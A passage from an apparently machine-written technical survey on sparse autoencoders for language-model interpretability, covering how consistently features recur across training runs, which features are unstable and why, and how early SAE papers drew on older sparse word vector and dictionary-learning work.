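They then took 118 axes from each language and matched them using words with the same meaning. This gave 47 groups of matching axes, 26 of which covered all three languages, including groups for film, religion and the army. Only 64 Japanese clusters had passed the 0.8 mark, so at least 54 of the 118 Japanese axes were less reliable than that. Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched axes were similar. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues read this figure as support for the matches, but it measures how far the judges agreed with each other, not how often they found the axes similar.

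The sparse word vectors most similar to SAEs have the least evidence of this kind. The main tests in the NNSE, SPOWV and SPINE papers measured readability and performance, not whether a second run would learn the same dimensions.

### Thirty percent or seventy-five?

In a paper first released in January 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed. On Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared 30 percent of their features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature in one of them had a match in about 75 percent of the other 95. This result is comparable to the 30 percent because we would also expect a single new run to recover about 75 percent of that SAE's features.

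| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | about 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Source of the activations | output of a neuron block | output of a neuron block | residual stream |
| Directions that must match | encoder and decoder | encoder and decoder | decoder |
| Features found again (%) | 30 | 42 | 75 |

The first two columns are from Paulo and Belrose. A blog post on the same project by their research group, EleutherAI, gives about 53 percent for a pair of TopK SAEs, so the figure varies even within one team's work.

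Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the dictionary grew, and the Llama dictionary is eight times the size of the GPT-2 one. But the effect isn't uniform. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, the share of features that nearly always returned fell only from 44.7 to 43.2 percent. On layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share that almost never returned rose from 6 to 47 percent.

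The size of the language model is a less likely cause of the gap. Gemma 2 2B is much larger than GPT-2, yet in the same study more of its features nearly always returned. Training time doesn't explain the gap, because longer training raises overlap, and the Pythia SAEs were trained on eight billion tokens, compared with one billion for the GPT-2 SAEs. The other main possible cause is the encoder condition. Measuring how much of the gap it accounts for would require applying both rules to both sets of SAEs.

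Whether features come back also depends on $K$, the number that may be active at once. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of $K$. With $K = 64$, 64 percent of features had a match in both other runs, compared with 56 percent at $K = 128$ and 3 percent at $K = 256$. Most features at $K = 256$ were never active, but even among the rest only about 16 percent had a match in both other runs. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active features is hardly sparse and has many ways to reproduce them.

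All three groups also fed the data to every run in the same order. That isolates the effect of the starting values, but it makes the runs easier to match, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge. An independent team with its own sample of text would probably find fewer of the same features.

New features keep appearing even after several training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35 percent of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The matching procedure paired it with a feature from another run that responded to characters embedded in longer words. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10, so someone who had trained only the other SAE would have missed the country-name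 feature.

### What the unstable features have in common

In the GPT-2 study, about 52 percent of features had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent had a match in at most 5 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable.

Unstable features mostly respond to spelling. The word "substring" occurs in 39 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable features. The word "phrase" is more common for stable features, occurring in 32 percent of their explanations compared with 4 percent for unstable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that start with "Tro", while a typical stable one responds to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly classified features as stable or unstable from the explanation alone in 88 percent of cases.

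Unstable features also tend to contribute little. They are active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and are usually weaker when active. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one. Losing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and the language model's predictions much less. The features were sampled at random, so a few unstable ones could still matter a great deal.

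Stability also distinguished a trained model from one with random weights, which explanation scores had failed to do. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer features were stable, although many still got high detection scores.

Individual unstable features change between runs, but their directions are far from random and span a similar space each time. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well on another run. The main directions of the space spanned by the unstable features in one SAE also described the unstable features of other SAEs nearly as well as their own.

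This can happen in a plane with no preferred axes. Suppose a language model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, and all times are equally common. Three features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees can reproduce every point exactly with at most two active, and so can three features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The first set needs one feature at strength 1 to reproduce the point at 0 degrees, while the second needs two, each at strength 1. The reverse is true for the point at 60 degrees.

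Over the whole circle, both sets have the same reconstruction error and the same sparsity penalty, so only the random start decides which one the SAE learns. Every direction in one set is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the other, a cosine of 0.5. Under the 0.7 rule, the two runs would therefore share no features, although both have recovered the same plane. If one set were turned by up to 45 degrees from the other, the features would count as shared, but a space with more dimensions allows many more ways to turn.

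Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a simulation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the eighty in almost every run, but the features in the plane came back only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2 the shared space is much larger than a plane. By a measure called effective rank, the unstable features fill the equivalent of 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and the stable ones about 620. A region that large constrains features only loosely, so the simulation shows just one possible cause of instability in real models. That cause is consistent with the effect of longer training. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8 percent. If unfinished training were the only cause of instability,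 the share should have kept falling.

### Crowded features return more often

Training dozens of SAEs to find out which features are stable takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from one run. Their best single predictor is neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given a random stable feature and a random unstable one, crowding correctly identifies the stable one 82 percent of the time. The figure is only 61 percent for how often a feature is active, and 87 percent for six such measures together. These figures leave out features that came back in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

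The researchers had expected isolated directions to recur more reliably than those in crowded regions. It seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, whereas directions in a crowded region would have room to turn, as in the plane. Instead, the directions in crowded regions recurred more reliably. The researchers suggest that these regions may contain important concepts that every run represents with many features.

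The matches above the 0.7 threshold are real, even in crowded regions, where a feature could pass by matching a nearby direction that means something else. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when the features are active. Matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, and the next-closest candidates had at most 0.03. Agreement was even higher in the most crowded regions. This does not contradict the account of shared subspaces, because that account concerns features that fail to return and the check covers features that did.

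The prediction also works on other models. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.82 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.83 scored by a classifier fitted on Pythia-410M's own labels. On GPT-2, the Pythia-70M classifier scored 0.77 after an adjustment for the different scale of GPT-2's activations. Without the adjustment it scored 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

### Should researchers aim for stability?

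Song and colleagues argue that the same features should come back when training is repeated, and that every paper on SAEs should report a consistency score. Labelling features takes a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the labels only if the same features return. If a company publishes features from private data, outsiders can't check them directly, but they can put more trust in a feature that several runs have found. Researchers also treat a feature as well defined when they use it for steering or unlearning.

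Song and colleagues also say that high consistency is achievable. On Pythia-160M, their best TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of 0.80. About 83 percent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, and a language model rated the similarity of their explanations at 8.3 out of 10 on average. For pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58, the average was 4.1. The 0.80 is a favourable figure because they also used PW-MCC to choose each design's settings. Rare features were much less consistent, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest group and 0.96 for the most common.

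They support the goal with a theorem. It guarantees a unique dictionary, up to order and scale, if no two different sets of weights with at most $k$ non-zero entries produce the same activation. It also requires perfect reconstruction and data that cover enough combinations of features. For a dictionary of $n$ features, the theorem uses

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, this is about $10^{363}$. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem itself promises nothing for a real SAE, and real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly either. The condition on weights also fails whenever three features lie in one plane and two can be active together, because each is then a weighted sum of the other two.

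Others doubt that a single correct dictionary exists. Paulo and Belrose regard the features from one run as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a geometric reason. They found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures along curves and curved surfaces. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly. An SAE can represent such a shape with a few directions that span it, or cover it with many features that each respond to a small part. Either method can work in several equally good ways, so we should expect results to differ between runs.

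On this view, a low match between single features may be only weak evidence that two SAEs have captured different things. A simulation by Song and colleagues supports this view. They gave an SAE twice as many features as the artificial data contained. The dictionary contained close matches for the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77, because several candidates were acceptable and the runs could learn different ones. Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of features whose activity is strongly linked, positively or negatively, and treating each group as the unit.

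Stability can't be the goal by itself, because unreadable features can be stable too. Singular value decomposition (SVD) returns the same axes in every run, including the unreadable axis on which "pear" had its largest value. An SAE team could also get a perfect stability score by starting every run from the same seed. A readable feature can also be unstable, as the one for court citations was.

Whether a researcher needs repeated runs therefore depends on the claim. Someone who steers a model with a feature can test the effect directly, so it doesn't matter whether another run would have found the same direction. Repeated runs are needed to support a claim that a model contains a certain concept as a separate unit, or that a list of features is complete. They are still needed if we accept Bhalla and colleagues' objection, but they should then be compared on something like subspaces or groups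 of features instead of individual features.

### Ways to make features more stable

The design of the SAE makes a large difference. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable (%) | Unstable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
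| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6 | 2.8 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active features, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The original ReLU design is by far the most stable but reconstructs its input least accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this design with smaller dictionaries reported that more than 90 percent of features were shared between training runs.

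Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK scoring higher. Their ReLU SAEs had many features that were almost never active, which lowers an average over all features. Gerasimov and colleagues added a training term that revives inactive features. That difference may explain the disagreement, but no one has tested it directly.

Changing the loss is another option. The usual reconstruction error gives most weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, so an SAE has little reason to settle the others. Let $r$ be the error vector $\hat{x} - x$ and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the squared length of $r$ with

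$$r'\,(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary error. At $\alpha = 1$ it is close to whitening the data first, as ICA does. Raising $\alpha$ could make the features more stable, but the explained variance fell substantially.

Gerasimov and colleagues summarise further constraints that other researchers have proposed. Archetypal SAEs, designed for image models, tie each direction to typical examples from the data. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstructions from them on text. Another method puts the features in a fixed order, much like the Matryoshka design. A third trains the SAE on text written by the language model, on the theory that outside text can be unfamiliar to the model.

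The most promising remedy in their own tests was to combine several runs. They pooled the features of many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It had far fewer unstable features than a normal SAE and nearly the same explained variance. On the SAEBench tests, its explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850 and its score for identifying a concept from one feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673, but its results on two tests that involve switching features off got slightly worse. Himberg and Hyvärinen made the same suggestion for ICA in 2003, recommending the centre of a cluster as a more reliable estimate than the component from any single run.

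Pooling multiplies the computation needed for training, although a modest number of runs was enough. It also deliberately discards any feature that only one run found, which would include ones like the court citation feature. During the brief final training, some of the selected features drifted towards directions that recur less often across runs, presumably because those directions improve the copy. The obvious next test is to build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs, with the data in a different order, and see how well they match.

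## Did the builders of sparse autoencoders use the older work?

Several ideas in sparse autoencoder (SAE) research, including combining several runs to find reliable features, have a precedent in work on word data. The first SAE papers' reference lists and baselines show which earlier work the researchers knew and used. They drew mainly on sparse coding, a method that Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model the visual cortex. The sparse word vectors of the 2010s influenced them less, and word intrusion, the main test of those vectors, did not influence them at all.

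### What three founding papers cite and test

| | Elhage and colleagues (2022) | Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | Bricken and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding | cited | cited | cited, several methods tried |
| Sparse word vectors | no | no | cited |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | no | run, but no work on it cited | not in the related-work section |
| Topic models | no | no | one method based on them |
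| Compared with | – | original axes, random directions, principal components, ICA | neurons, a model with random weights |

*Toy Models of Superposition* cites 57 works. It uses Mikolov's finding that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen" as evidence that networks represent properties as directions. Elhage and colleagues also explain why the individual axes of a word vector have no special meaning, using the same invertible-matrix argument that applies to word2vec. One footnote uses the reasoning behind ICA, that a sum of many sparse variables looks more Gaussian than the variables themselves, without mentioning ICA.

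They did not cite the word-vector literature, but they did cite other work by some of its researchers. One of the 57 works is a 2019 paper on storing several neural networks in one set of weights. Three of its five authors, Brian Cheung, Yubei Chen and Olshausen, also worked on a paper from the same year about splitting word vectors into sparse factors.

For networks that already have superposition, Elhage and colleagues proposed looking for an overcomplete set of directions, which they called "a relatively standard *sparse coding* problem". They listed several difficulties. For example, it would be hard to know how many features to look for, and the matrix to factor might have millions of neurons on one side and billions of tokens on the other. Topic modellers had struggled for years to choose the number of topics, as Wallach and colleagues' work shows.

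Cunningham and colleagues made the most use of an older method, by running ICA as a baseline. It did better than the other alternatives to the SAE. They suggested this was because ICA looks for directions with far-from-Gaussian values, and SAE features with higher kurtosis tended to have slightly higher explanation scores. (The correlation is 0.24 in their text but 0.15 in their table.) An ICA direction is active for roughly half of all inputs, whereas an SAE feature is active for few. To make the comparison fairer, they also tried allowing only the strongest few ICA directions to be active at once, but this reduced the SAE's lead only slightly.

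Bricken and colleagues knew of the work on sparse word vectors. In their related-work section, they credit Faruqui, Arora, the SPINE paper and Word2Sense, which builds on latent Dirichlet allocation. But they adopted none of its human tests. They wrote that they had looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working but found none satisfactory. They relied instead on inspection, how often features were active, reconstruction error and artificial data with known features. One member of the team also rated randomly chosen features on a scale that went up to 14, with points for confidence in an interpretation and for how well the examples fitted it. Unlike an intrusion test, this rating had no correct answer to check the judge against.

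Their comparison with a random model was early evidence that automatic scores can mislead. The random model had a higher median explanation score than the trained model, though the trained model did better in human ratings. More of the random model's features responded to a single token, which makes a description easy to write and to score. Heap and colleagues made this problem widely known in 2025, but the result was already in an appendix in 2023.

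### A dictionary for BERT

Two years before these SAEs, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) moved from word vectors to activations in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They started from the work of Faruqui and Arora and from an example that wrote "apple" as a sparse sum, with weights of 0.22 on mobile phones and IT, 0.16 on fruit, 0.11 on organisms and 0.09 on desserts. They treated an activation as a context-dependent word vector and expected that it could also be written as a sparse sum.

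Yun and colleagues studied BERT, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. Their method is close to non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), which also has no encoder. They trained one dictionary for all 12 layers, because each layer adds to the output of the earlier ones and a direction that appears early should persist. They gave frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate. Training took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

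With a shared dictionary, Yun and colleagues could follow a direction through the model. One direction stands for the verb "left", in the sense of going away. Before the first layer, its strongest examples also include left hands and left wings. By layer 4, they contain only the verb. To measure this, Yun and colleagues used the direction's value to predict whether "left" was a verb in sentences that linguists had labelled. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 96.5 percent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The direction's classifier had an easier task, though, because it only had to handle one word, while the BERT model had to handle all of them.

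Some patterns appear only in later layers. One direction is active on converted units, such as inches followed by centimetres in brackets. None of its top 200 examples fit this description at layer 4 or layer 6, but 64.5 percent did at layer 8 and 95.5 percent at layer 10.

Yun and colleagues also tested their labels by editing texts. A direction they labelled "consecutive adjectives" had a strength of 9.5 on a review that called an album's songs exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling and fun. Replacing these with unfavourable adjectives lowered the strength to 8.2, and replacing them with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic" lowered it to 6.2. The label therefore seems incomplete, because the direction responds more strongly to adjectives that express a judgement.

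They changed only the text, not the activations, so they didn't test whether BERT uses these directions. It's also unclear how large the dictionary was. They write that such a dictionary typically has more directions than dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues say this one had fewer, which would keep it from fully separating features in superposition.

Yun and colleagues didn't use an intrusion test or compare their directions with random ones, although they knew the paper by Faruqui and colleagues, which had used human judges. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists papers on sparse representations and how each was evaluated. Four of the five listed from 2012 to 2017 used word intrusion. For the BERT dictionary and the first SAEs, the entry is "qualitative interpretability". That understates the evaluation by Bricken and colleagues, who also reported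 ratings and explanation scores, but human tests with a right answer had indeed fallen out of use.

Ignorance of the older work can't fully explain the change, which began with researchers who built directly on word vectors. The neglect is also older than SAEs. In 2009, Chang and colleagues were already complaining that people who built topic models were reluctant to examine what was inside their models.

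### Two research communities

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how two groups separately came to study the inside of language models. One came from natural language processing (NLP). It had published studies of linguistic structure in neural networks since 2016 and had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018. The other group started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work that traces how a network computes something, to distinguish it from the dominant method in vision, which highlights the pixels that most affect a network's answer.

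The approach was new in computer vision. The researchers around Olah, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the group's goals and methods in this field continued work that NLP researchers were already doing. Many newcomers had no background in NLP and had joined because they worried about dangerous AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know this community was growing.

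In popular guides for newcomers, the reading on language models started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so it left out every sparse word vector method from NNSE to Word2Sense. When mechanistic interpretability researchers began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers publicly complained that the new work was reinventing existing tools. One lesson from the earlier NLP work concerns random baselines. By 2019, NLP researchers had found that some probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Similarly, a random model later got better explanation scores than a trained one.

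Saphra and Wiegreffe have themselves published on the NLP side, though they discussed their account with Olah and Neel Nanda. Their account fits Cunningham and colleagues well, because they cite sparse coding and the BERT dictionary but none of the papers on sparse word vectors. It fits Bricken and colleagues less well, because they cite several of those papers and thank Olshausen for comments on a draft. Bricken and colleagues knew the older work but treated it as background.

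Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and credited earlier speculation, the mathematics of compressed sensing (recovering a sparse vector from a few measurements) and theories of how the brain codes information. The new contributions they claimed were a direct demonstration that a network can learn superposition in ordinary training, and a theory of when it does. Cunningham and colleagues emphasised that their method needs no labels and takes far less computing power than training the language model. They also used it to find which features a model relies on for a particular task.

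Bricken and colleagues aimed to show in detail that an SAE can find readable features that affect the model's output and don't correspond to neurons. They credited Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who had published an interim report on SAEs, with focusing on the method earlier. They also stressed how much harder it is to find more directions than there are dimensions, which Faruqui and colleagues had already done for word vectors in 2015. The larger novelty was applying the method to a working model's internal state and then changing that state.

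### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

A word vector stays the same wherever the word occurs, while an activation changes with the context. This weakens the older lesson that a word's rare senses are hard to recover because they make up only a small part of its vector. By layer 4, BERT has almost completely separated the verb "left" from the direction "left", so a dictionary doesn't have to.

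Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of features for "the" in different contexts, including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. The sparsity penalty may be responsible, because it favours features that combine a word with its context. But the language model may also need the combination. If it represented "the" and physics separately, it could only add its predictions for words that follow "the" to its predictions for words in physics. A combined feature lets it favour nouns from physics more sharply. Bricken and colleagues think the second explanation is at least partly true.

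Word frequency also matters more for an SAE than for a method trained on a list of word vectors, where "the" is one example among thousands. In a sample of eight billion tokens, "the" occurs hundreds of millions of times, so an SAE can reduce its total error by giving the word many features. Yun and colleagues reduced the weight of frequent words for this reason, but Bricken and colleagues sampled tokens without adjusting for frequency. SPINE warned that a dictionary stops showing what things have in common if it divides them too finely, and that warning therefore still applies.

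The contrast also doesn't apply to all the older work. Topic models can assign the same word to different topics in different places, so the lessons about judging topics and choosing how many to use came from a method that already took some account of context.

The lesson about rotation applies almost unchanged to the residual stream, because context does not make the original axes readable. Cunningham and colleagues found that these axes were no more interpretable than random directions. Yun and colleagues also reported that BERT's axes had no clear meaning and compared them to those of ordinary word vectors.

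### From 15,000 words to eight billion activations

SPINE learned 1,000 units from 15,000 word vectors, or 15 words per unit. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary had 131,072 features learned from eight billion activations, or about 61,000 activations per feature. Even a feature active on one token in a million would appear about 8,000 times in that sample.

This makes the older results on the best dictionary size a poor guide. SPINE's vectors performed much worse with 2,000 units, but that experiment had only 7.5 words per unit. Bricken and colleagues found that more data made features look sharper and easier to interpret, though they judged this by eye. Their activations were less varied than their number suggests, because they collected 250 tokens from each of 40 million texts, and tokens from the same text often share features.

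Some SAEs are closer in scale to the older methods than others. In the same year, Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on 5 to 50 million activations, and a run took less than an hour on one graphics card. That is still far more than 15,000 words, but at most 1/160 of eight billion.

Researchers still need to repeat training even with more data, since some features stayed unstable in the longest runs by Gerasimov and colleagues. More data also doesn't show them how many features to look for, since Bricken and colleagues kept finding new and rarer ones as they enlarged the dictionary. The lesson about human judges matters more at this scale. Three workers could test all of SPINE's 1,000 dimensions in a few days, but nobody can do this for 131,072 features, so researchers depend on automatic scores and have to check them against human judgments.

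### Switching a feature off

The most important difference is that an activation is part of a running computation, so a researcher can change it and see what the model does next. With word vectors, a researcher can delete a dimension and rerun a classifier, but the result depends on that classifier, which someone trained separately for one task.

Bricken and colleagues tested a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of their tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they set the feature to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed in a way that fitted their interpretation. An SAE's training uses only the activations, not their effects on the output, so these effects are separate evidence that the feature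 is more than a pattern in the text.

The older work relied on readability as the main evidence for a dimension, and a later test shows a weakness in that approach. The language model Claude read a feature's description and judged which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74 percent for sparse autoencoder features, 53 percent for neurons and 50 percent, no better than guessing, for features from the random model. Explanation scores based on what activates a feature had ranked the random model highest, so testing a feature's effects can catch an error that testing its readability misses.

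Such clear results may be harder to get from larger models. The model in this study had one layer, so a feature's effect on the output was almost proportional to its strength. In a deeper model, later layers can transform or cancel the effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that NLP researchers had changed neurons to test their role before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The advantage therefore comes from studying a working network rather than from SAEs.

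Intervention experiments need baselines as much as readability tests do. Cunningham and colleagues gave a model sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, stopping just before the name, which should be "Bob". They then copied in feature values from a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and measured how closely the model's output matched its output for that version. SAE features needed fewer changes than principal components to reach the same match. But they left ICA out of this experiment, although it had been the strongest alternative in their readability test.

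Intervening on a feature also can't show that it is the right unit. In the earlier example of the time of day as a point on a circle, adding any direction from either dictionary would move the model towards a particular time, so both dictionaries would pass a steering test even though they share no features. Researchers would discover that the choice between them was arbitrary only by repeating the training.
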